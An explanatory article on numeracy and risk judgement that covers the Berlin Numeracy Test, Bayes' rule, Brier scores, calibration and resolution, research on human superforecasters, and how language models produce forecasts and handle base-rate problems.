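# Numeracy and risk judgement in language models and human forecasters

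## Numeracy, probability and how forecasts are scored

Numeracy is the ability to understand numbers, calculate with them and draw conclusions from them. It ranges from telling the time or reading a price to working with fractions, percentages and probabilities. Psychologists who study decisions care mostly about the more advanced skills, because people have to understand probabilities to decide whether to buy insurance or sail before a storm. In the past few years, researchers have begun giving similar problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict the next word by training on very large quantities of text. Researchers can now compare the models with students, doctors, the general public and the small groups of people with the best records at forecasting world events.

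Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, use "statistical numeracy" for the part of numeracy that concerns probabilities and proportions, and "risk literacy" for the ability to interpret information about risk and act on it. They introduced the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test because the standard eleven-question test had become too easy for educated people. In their sample of 300 Berliners, mostly current or former university students, the average score on the older test was 88%. They and others tried the new test on 5,336 people in 15 countries.

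The first question on the Berlin test describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a choir. Of the 500 members, 100 are men; of the 500 other inhabitants, 300 are men. The test-taker must find the probability that a man drawn at random is a member. The town has 100 + 300 = 400 men, and 100 of them are in the choir, so the answer is 100/400, or 25%. Only 52% of the Berlin sample got it right, with pen and paper but no calculator. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right group to divide by is hard. Dividing 100 by 500 gives 20%, which is the probability that a choir member is a man. Dividing by 1,000 gives 10%, the probability that a random inhabitant is both a man and a choir member.

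### What "risk" covers

The choir question supplies every figure, so a person only has to calculate. Some real risks are almost as simple to work out. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) begins with an example of risk as a relative frequency, the 1 in 3.5 million annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States between 1970 and 2007. That figure comes from counting deaths and dividing.

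There are no past wars with a nuclear-armed North Korea to count, so a probability for one has to be an estimate of how strongly the evidence supports it. Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that one-off events have numerical probabilities. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that a frequency always depends on which cases are counted as similar (the reference class). Mellers and colleagues take a practical approach. They ask people to assign probabilities to hundreds of such events, then check how accurate those probabilities were once the outcomes are known.

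Judging a risk also means considering how much the outcome would hurt. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 and a 20% chance of losing $500 are both "risks", but the first is less likely and has the larger expected loss ($500 against $100). Whether to pay to avoid a loss also depends on what it would do to the person who bears it, which a probability doesn't measure. Everyday speech and much research use "risk" for all of this. Cokely and colleagues list definitions that range from the spread of a probability distribution to exposure to danger. A person or a model may calculate well but estimate badly, and may or may not weigh harms sensibly.

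### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is how common an outcome is in the relevant group before one knows anything about the particular case. In the choir town the base rate of membership is 50%. Learning that the person is a man brings it down to 25%, because men are scarcer inside the choir than outside it. Bayes' rule is the general recipe for such revisions. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

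P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is the hypothesis's base rate, multiplied by how often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true, and divided by how often the evidence turns up overall.

The hardest question on the Berlin test requires Bayes' rule. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with probability 20%, and one of any other colour with probability 5%. What is the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red? Here "red" is the hypothesis and "poisonous" the evidence, so the answer is (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.04/0.08 = 50%. This is easier to see in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, 200 are red and 40 of those are poisonous; 800 are not red and 40 of those are poisonous too. A red mushroom is four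 times as likely to be poisonous, but there are only a quarter as many red ones, so half of the 80 poisonous mushrooms are red. Someone who compared only the 20% and the 5%, as if red mushrooms were as common as the rest, would arrive at 80%. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its particular evidence while giving the base rate too little weight.

Base rates matter just as much when forecasters have to find them themselves. A forecaster estimating how likely a prime minister is to lose office this year can start with how often prime ministers in similar positions have lost office, and then turn to the news. Mellers and colleagues trained their volunteers to do this and to try several reference classes, because choosing one is itself a judgement.

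### The Brier score

Estimates are weak evidence of skill until someone scores them, which requires a number rather than vague words. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds than that.

The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 has done worse than that. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event does not happen, a 60% forecast scores 0.36 and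 a 99% forecast scores 0.98.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, which is the main reason forecasters use it. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and understating it as 60% also gives 0.20. Any figure other than 80% gives a worse expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

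A forecaster who is right on average can still score badly on a single question. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The correct probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast scores about 0.69, while a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0. Over many rolls the 100% forecast does much worse, so comparing forecasters means little without a large number of questions.

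Comparing forecasters fairly also requires giving them the same questions or adjusting for difficulty, because anyone can get a good score on easy questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) draws fresh questions every two weeks from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and from databases of prices, conflicts and the like. It includes only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark uses the crowd's latest forecast in place of the outcome and scores each forecast by its squared distance from it, which favours anyone who agrees with the crowd.

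Two variants of the Brier score are common. Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure, so always saying 50% scores 0.5. The ForecastBench leaderboard has used the other variant, the Brier Index, since March 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50% and 0.09 becomes 70%. The conversion does not change the ranking of forecasters. Higher is better, but 70% does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged after a reader objected that the index is not strictly proper. On a single question it equals 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards rounding to 0 or 100%.

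Under either variant, the Brier score barely penalises errors among very small probabilities, which is where many of the worst harms are. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the danger tenfold but worsens their score by only 0.00008 on average. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. The score also doesn't account for how severe the harm would be.

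### Calibration and resolution

A single Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not.

In a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100, Anna forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. Ben says 60% on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days. He says 40% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. He is poorly calibrated, since his forecasts should have been 90% and 10%, but he can tell wet days from dry ones, and he scores 0.18. A clerk who knows nothing about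 the weather could lower Ben's score to 0.09 by changing each 60% to 90% and each 40% to 10%.

No clerk can do the same for Anna, because her forecasts carry no information about which days are which. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, put the general point this way: statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle, and cannot improve resolution. The Brier score splits accordingly:

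Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened when that forecast was given (for Ben, 0.3² = 0.09). Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate (for Ben, 0.4² = 0.16). Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.25 for a town where it rains on half the days. Ben's Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.18.

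### Superforecasters and Pro forecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting some 500 world events, from leadership changes to pandemics. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers made over a million forecasts. At the end of each year its leaders picked the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them to work together. In the second year there were five teams of twelve, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The superforecasters did not slide back towards the average, although several experts had predicted that they would because they had only been lucky. They also scored well on tests of numeracy, among other things.

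"Superforecaster" is now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc. Hatch, writing for the company in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, says that candidates need at least 100 questions on its public site to be considered for certification, and insists that the paid "Pros" of Metaculus, a rival forecasting platform, are not Superforecasters. Metaculus replied that its Pros have multi-year records, with at least 176 resolved questions each and a median above 900, and that by its own estimate all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform. The dispute is partly commercial, but the two groups were selected differently, so a result against one does not automatically hold against the other.

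In both cases the human benchmark is usually a group. Karger and colleagues, for example, recruited 39 superforecasters, let them see and discuss each other's forecasts, and took the median answer to each question.

### How a language model produces a forecast

A model's forecast starts with a prompt, the text that a person or program sends it. The template in *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about quantities, is fairly typical. It casts the model as a "calibrated forecasting assistant", sets out the question, some background and the rules for settling the answer, and offers a tool for searching news articles. (It goes on to request a range of values; most other tests request a probability.)

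Search matters because a model's training data stop at some date and so miss later news. In the simpler systems that Karger and colleagues tried, a model writes search queries, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. More recent systems work as agents, choosing each action in light of the last. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which each new query can depend on what earlier ones found. Search can also spoil tests on past events, because an article from after the forecast date can reveal the answer.

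When a prompt asks only for a probability, the model replies with just a number. Karger and colleagues also used prompts that lead the model through steps, such as restating the question, before it gives a forecast. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, do something similar without the instructions. The model's stated probability is the figure it writes at the end, say 70%.

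A single run of a forecasting system is unreliable because it may miss a key article, settle on the wrong base rate or produce an odd forecast. System builders therefore combine many runs. Karger and colleagues merged nine forecasts, from three models with three prompts each. Alur and colleagues found the plain average surprisingly hard to beat. When they had a model read all the forecasts and settle on a final one, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervising model that looked for disagreements in the written reasoning and ran further searches to resolve them.

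Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so an event that should get 85% may get 60%. They suspect that the cause is the stage of training in which developers reward answers that people like. The last step in their system corrects for this by moving forecasts away from 50%, using a formula fitted to past results. One simple version raises the odds to a power. For example, a forecast of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, which cubed is about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. The Good Judgment Project had used the same method on the averaged forecasts of its human volunteers.

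In *LEAP* (2026), the language model judges each piece of evidence separately and an explicit probability model combines the judgements. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, place all these systems on one scale, from a single prompt to an agent with many tools, and warn that added complexity is not in itself evidence of better accuracy. A score depends on the whole set-up as well as the model. On one set of questions, Karger and colleagues got 0.136 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 0.122 from the same model when its prompt included the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* separates the model from the set-up by running the major models on one fixed prompt and letting developers enter their own bots in a separate contest, where the Pros were still ahead in the spring of 2026.

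The stated probability is easy to confuse with the probabilities a language model uses to choose its words. A model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose it writes that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. That figure is its forecast for the election, but its internal probability of writing "70" at that point might have been 0.35, with 0.25 on "65" and the rest spread over other figures. Since the program normally picks each next piece at random in proportion to these internal probabilities, the same question can produce 70% on one run and 65% on the next. Researchers can also restrict the model to answering "yes" or "no" and read off the internal probability of "yes", which may differ from the percentage the model would have written.

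## What numeracy does for human forecasters

About three quarters of American adults cannot convert "1 in 1,000" to a percentage, according to a national survey cited in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013). On easier questions in the same survey, 40% could not work out 1% of 1,000, 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage, and a quarter could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk of getting a disease. The three-quarters figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the answer is 0.1% and someone who misplaces the decimal point may still understand what 1 in 1,000 means. Failing to pick out the largest risk is harder to put down to a minor error.

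Younger people, men and people with more schooling tend to score higher on numeracy tests, but many highly educated people do badly. Numeracy is fairly distinct from general intelligence, and people can improve it with teaching and practice.

According to Trevena and colleagues, less numerate people tend to overestimate risks, and their judgements change less when the size of the risk changes. Because the figures mean less to them, other things influence them more, including their mood and labels such as "poor" or "excellent" beside a number.

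### Denominator neglect and wording

Denominator neglect is the habit of focusing on how many times something happened and giving too little weight to how many times it could have happened. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment in which people rated cancer as a bigger risk when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, a rate nearly twice as high.

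The same review covers a larger experiment on a made-up heart drug, with nationally representative samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans. Some participants read that 80 of the 800 patients who did not take the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who took it. The death rates are 10% and 5%, so the drug halves the risk. Someone who compares only the deaths, 80 and 5, will think it prevents 94% of them. Participants estimated how many patients in 1,000 would die with the drug and without it, and the researchers calculated the implied risk reduction from these answers. In the less numerate half of the sample, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% in the more numerate half.

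Other participants saw the group sizes the other way round, with 40 deaths among 800 treated patients and 10 among 100 untreated ones. The drug still halves the risk, but the raw counts now make it look dangerous. Of the less numerate participants, 67% underestimated the benefit, compared with 19% of the more numerate.

Denominator neglect can't be the whole explanation. When the two patient groups were the same size, comparing the deaths gave the right answer, yet 56% of the less numerate participants and 6% of the more numerate still got it wrong. Only exact answers counted as correct, which somewhat raised everyone's error rate. When the patient groups differed in size, adding a grid of circles, one per patient, with the deaths in black, cut wrong answers from 74% to 42% among the less numerate and from 26% to 15% among the more numerate.

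The same risk can also seem larger or smaller depending on how it is written. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four surveys with 5,520 people in the United Kingdom, run in the summer of 2020. A person's chance of dying after catching the virus seemed higher when it was given as a number out of 10,000 than as a percentage. The effects were generally small. Trevena and colleagues cite evidence that this difference is larger for people with low numeracy.

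A percentage can also mislead when the speaker doesn't say what it is a percentage of. In an example from Trevena and colleagues, a doctor tells a patient that an antidepressant carries a "30-50% chance" of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have them, but some patients think something will go wrong in 30% of their own sexual encounters. The choir question on the Berlin test was hard for the same reason.

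### Does numeracy predict accuracy?

Numeracy might matter less for forecasting whether a president will survive the year, because the forecaster has no table of deaths to misread. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), researchers on the Good Judgment Project, tested this in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. They analysed 743 people who had taken part in both of the first two years of the forecasting tournament and had made at least 30 forecasts each. The tournament had 199 questions over those two years, and participants had taken a battery of psychological tests beforehand.

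The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They are negative here because people who scored higher on the tests had smaller forecast errors. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a measure accounts for.

| Measure | Correlation with forecast error |
|---|---|
| Numeracy (three questions) | −0.09 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
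| Cognitive reflection (resisting an obvious wrong answer) | −0.15 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Raven's matrices (finding patterns in shapes) | −0.23 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts made per question | −0.49 |

Numeracy comes last. Its correlation with Brier scores was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. But the test could hardly tell these forecasters apart, because all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and between 86% and 93% got each of the three questions right. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently the questions rank people, was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A common correction for unreliable measurement divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (0.11 for numeracy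 and 0.88 for the Brier scores). This gives a correlation of about −0.29, which would put numeracy level with teamwork. The correction is very rough when reliability is so low, and the fairest reading is that the study could not measure the effect of numeracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute later gave a much longer set of tests to a much more ordinary group of people. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports two rounds, the first with 170 people recruited on Facebook and the second with 1,194 people. The tests produced 20 scores, covering skills such as numeracy, reading graphs, vocabulary, finding patterns and updating on evidence. Participants also forecast the future values of quantities in economics, politics and entertainment, on 15 questions in the first round and 36 in the second. The combined test scores correlated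 with forecast error at about −0.7 in the first round and −0.67 in the second, so they account for nearly half the variation in error.

The best test for its length measured denominator neglect. Helmer (2026) describes the task in *Denominator Neglect*. People choose between lotteries of gold and silver coins, and should pick the one with the higher proportion of gold. A typical trap offers 9 gold coins in 100 against 1 in 10. The task takes two or three minutes, and Merkle and colleagues found that scores on it alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. The Berlin Numeracy Test was less informative about a typical person, but more useful for distinguishing between people near the top.

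These correlations are far higher than those from the Good Judgment Project, for several reasons. People recruited on Facebook differ more in ability than volunteers with degrees, and a wider range produces higher correlations. The tests were also longer. The forecasting questions involved extending a series of numbers, which probably rewards numeracy more than judging whether a leader will resign does. And anyone who clicked through carelessly would have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which would raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to skill.

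A good part of what the coin task measures may be general reasoning, because people who did well on it also tended to do well on Raven's matrices and tests of cognitive reflection. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the main paper from this project, by Himmelstein and colleagues, reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning still predicted accuracy after controlling for conventional measures of intelligence. This is the best evidence that being good with probabilities helps forecasters beyond the effect of general intelligence.

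The full test takes an hour and includes some real forecasting questions. According to the paper's abstract, it explains 75% of the variation in accuracy. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a summary by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, gives lower figures of more than 60% for the full test and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. The gap between the last two figures matters here because the real forecasting questions measure forecasting skill directly and don't help explain where it comes from.

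### Training and precise numbers

If numeracy matters, teaching people to handle probabilities should make them better forecasters. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, so differences in who chooses to take a course can't explain the results. The trainees learned to look for base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models when available, and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. The module took less than an hour, and in each of the project's four seasons the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the untrained.

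That is a good result for an hour of training, though not all of it comes from numeracy. The training covered some calculation, but much of it taught people where to look for a starting figure. The correlation between training and accuracy (−0.17) is also much weaker than that between teamwork and accuracy. The project assigned both at random.

Good forecasters also use more precise numbers than most people would think worthwhile. Intelligence agencies have traditionally preferred words such as "likely", believing that a figure like 78% implies more knowledge of world politics than anyone can have. Researchers can test that view by rounding existing forecasts to match the words and scoring them again.

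Comparing a forecaster's scores before and after rounding shows whether their fine distinctions carry any information. Suppose "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80% and a reader takes it to mean the midpoint, 67.5%. If a forecaster says 78% and such events do happen 78% of the time, rounding to 67.5% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.78 − 0.675)², or about 0.011. If the forecaster's 78% events happen no more often than their 67.5% events, the extra detail is noise and rounding does not worsen the score.

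Across 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, rounding to the categories recommended to US intelligence analysts consistently made the forecasts worse. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule, and it was larger for better forecasters. Tetlock reports that superforecasters lost accuracy even when rounding only to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20. Apparently, most people's percentages are no more precise than a few broad categories, but a small number of people can distinguish a 70% chance from a 75% chance.

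### When numerate people misread data

People who can do a calculation don't always do it. There are well-documented shortcuts that people take with a two-by-two table of results. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) describes several, including looking only at the largest number and comparing the total number of cases that fit a theory with the total that don't. The reliable method is to calculate two rates and compare them.

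The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,111 American adults had to interpret a table where shortcuts give the wrong answer. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream saw their rash improve and 75 saw it get worse. Among people who did not use it, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The largest number is for users who improved, which makes the cream look effective. Adding up the cases that fit the theory that the cream works also makes it look effective, because 223 + 21 = 244 cases fit and 75 + 107 = 182 don't. But 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, so people did better without the cream. More numerate participants were more likely to get this right.

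Kahan and colleagues then gave other participants the same numbers with new labels. The table now compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and showed whether crime had gone down or up. Participants were better at reading the table when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan's explanation, which he calls motivated numeracy, is that people accept a first impression that pleases them and only check one that doesn't. Numerate people are better at checking, so they end up further apart.

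Emil Persson and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication, committing to their analysis before collecting the data. They found much weaker support for Kahan's finding that numeracy widens the gap, which is now in doubt. There is stronger evidence for the more modest conclusion that numeracy doesn't protect people from reading data to suit their politics.

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to check forecasts that favour their own side, because those forecasts get a Brier score too. Some of the benefit of a tournament may come from this. Mellers and colleagues also measured actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs, and found that it predicted accuracy only weakly.

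### How much of the skill is numeracy

Numeracy seems to be more a basic requirement for forecasting than what makes a forecaster excellent. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about people of below-average ability than about those at the top. Telling the Future likewise notes that the Forecasting Proficiency Test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. About a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile.

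Among people who already meet the requirement, habits and working conditions matter more. Mellers and colleagues found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and training and teamwork for about 12%. How often people updated their forecasts and how long they spent on them accounted for 29%. All these predictors together accounted for 41%, less than the sum of the shares because they overlap. Numeracy is only a small part of the 10%.

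The figure for updating needs care because a forecaster who returns to a question in its final week has seen more news than one who answered only once, and will score better for that reason alone. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other effects remained strong. So frequent updating is mostly a sign that someone keeps gathering information, and it doesn't show that they judged the question better at the start. It still improves the forecasts a decision-maker gets. More intelligent forecasters also revised more often, which explained part of the benefit of intelligence.

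The evidence for teamwork is stronger because the project assigned people to teams at random. People in teams of about 15 were more accurate than people who worked alone. They shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised each other's, which involves very little calculation.

Practice seems to matter too. The correlation between Raven's matrices and accuracy weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted this if practice could make up for some differences in ability. But Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a later tournament, so practice does not cancel the advantage.

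Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book about superforecasters, puts the average superforecaster at about the 80th percentile for IQ. Many are good at mathematics but say they seldom use it explicitly when forecasting. It seems to give them a feel for probabilities, including a readiness to move from 70% to 75% when the news warrants it.

No test of ability has replaced a track record as a predictor of forecasting accuracy. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) conclude that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recount that the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters on past accuracy alone, after seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions.

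## Calculating risk from stated numbers

A textbook probability problem supplies the base rate and every other figure, so it tests only whether the solver can combine them, whereas forecasters have to find their own base rates. The mushroom question on the Berlin Numeracy Test is an example. Psychologists have used similar problems since the 1970s because so many people get them wrong, and researchers now give them to language models too.

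### One problem worked two ways

Suppose 1% of the people in a town have an illness. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it (the hit rate) and 10% of those who do not (the false-positive rate). If someone picked at random tests positive, what is the probability that this person is ill?

By Bayes' rule, the probability of illness given a positive test is the share of the town that is ill and tests positive, divided by the share that tests positive. People who are ill and test positive make up 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of the town, and people who are healthy and test positive make up 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. The total share testing positive is 0.108, so the probability is 0.009/0.108, or 8.3%.

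The calculation is shorter with counts of people. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 990 of those test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, which is again 8.3%.

The typical wrong answer is 90%. Some people get it by repeating the hit rate, and others by neglecting the base rate, as in the mushroom problem, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) is also 90%. The test is informative, since a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to 8.3%. The probability stays low because there are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so even if only a small share of them test positive, there are many false alarms.

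Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. The group sizes already reflect the base rate, so the solver only has to divide 90 by the sum of 90 and 990. Counts such as "90 out of 100 ill people and 10 out of 100 healthy people" are equivalent to percentages. They make the two groups the same size, so the solver has to account for the base rate separately.

### How people do

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published the best-known comparison of the two formats in 1995. Their students solved about 16% of such problems when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles found lower averages of 4% and 24%, so about three quarters of people still failed with natural frequencies.

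*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (Araya, 2025) describes a study of children aged roughly nine to twelve. The children could not solve the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities. With natural frequencies, they improved from one school year to the next, and the oldest did as well as adults given probabilities. Adults do badly with probabilities, so matching them is a modest result, but the children had no formal training in the subject.

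Araya favours the explanation that counts help because human minds evolved to count whole things and events, and handle abstract proportions poorly. But counts also require less arithmetic, which would explain much of the benefit without evolution. According to research Araya cites, though, many people with a formal mathematical education turn the counts back into percentages, apparently out of habit, and then make the usual mistakes.

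People who miscalculate a risk tend to answer with one of the numbers in the problem, such as the hit rate or the base rate, instead of combining them. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, call this value selection bias.

### Early chatbots

Talboy and Fuller tested the chatbots of 2023 on several classic reasoning problems, including the standard one about mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer. In the problem, 10 of every 1,000 women aged forty who go for screening have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 get a positive result, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. In August 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 added up the 103 positive results and divided 8 by 103 to get about 7.8%, the correct probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

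Other chatbots were less reliable. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer in March but said 40–50% in August. Google's Bard said 10% in March and was nearly right in August. Talboy and Fuller recorded only one answer per model in each session, so these changes could be due to differences between versions or just between runs. The problem was also easy for a model because it was stated in counts and is so famous that the training data probably included the solution many times.

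Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem. They wrote that "very few" women have breast cancer, that some of those women test positive and that some women without cancer do too, and asked for a numerical guess. GPT-4 answered about 10%. They count this as an error and interpret it as the incidence of the disease, but the incidence in their numerical version was 1%. Their correct answer, 7.7%, also comes from the numerical version and cannot be derived from the words alone. GPT-4's guess is close to 7.7%, so it is poor evidence of base-rate neglect.

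Bard's answer to the same prompt is much better evidence. It made up a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and concluded that 80 of every 100 women with a positive test have cancer. It gave no figure for how common the disease is, even though the prompt began by describing it as rare.

Later models were still no better than people on some tasks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials with GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). Both came close to human performance on a Bayesian reasoning task, though their reasoning was more rigid and rule-based. The "hypocrisy" is a mismatch between a model's own answers and its ratings of the competence and morality of an imaginary person who did the same task. Psychologists had already found this mismatch in people.

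### Current models on tabulated problems

The most detailed test of current models is Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It mainly tested whether models are less biased when they give five estimates, each with a weight, instead of a single one. One of its five experiments covers base rates, and the others cover anchoring, hindsight, conjunctions and default options. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan in October 2026, before the main data collection.

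Jhang tested six set-ups: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, and two models that anyone can download and run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off. Jhang asked each question in a fresh conversation, without tools or web search.

Jhang wrote new scenarios for the base-rate experiment so that models could not use a memorised answer to the mammography problem. Every scenario was presented with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, in percentages and in counts out of 10,000. Half the problems used the worked example's hit rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 10%, and the other half used 80% and 5%.

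Changing only the base rate shows how much weight a model gives it. The method is easiest to follow in odds. A positive test is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by nine:

| Base rate | Odds before the test | Odds after a positive test | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
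| 30% | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 | 79.4% |

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by nine is the same as adding a constant, so the answers of a solver who uses Bayes' rule rise by as much as the base rate does, giving a slope of 1. Someone who ignores the base rate gives the same answer all three times and has a slope of 0. Partial neglect gives a slope between 0 and 1. Jhang also measured the average error, because a solver could have a slope of 1 and still be wrong by the same factor every time.

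All six set-ups had slopes between 1.000 and 1.002 when they gave a single answer. Qwen3-8B had the largest average error, 0.02 percentage points. The others were off by 0.003 points or less, about what rounding would produce. The set-ups did equally well with percentages and counts, whereas people do several times better with counts. When Jhang repeated 48 of the questions, both Gemini set-ups gave the same figures every time.

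Under the published plan, Jhang would report the base-rate results without a formal test if the models were near-perfect in a trial run. In that trial, every set-up came within one percentage point of the correct answer on all 48 questions, so the plan called for no formal test.

Asking for five weighted estimates slightly reduced accuracy in some models. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same correct figure five times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spread its estimates around the correct figure, as if the question had no exact answer, and its average error rose from almost nothing to one percentage point.

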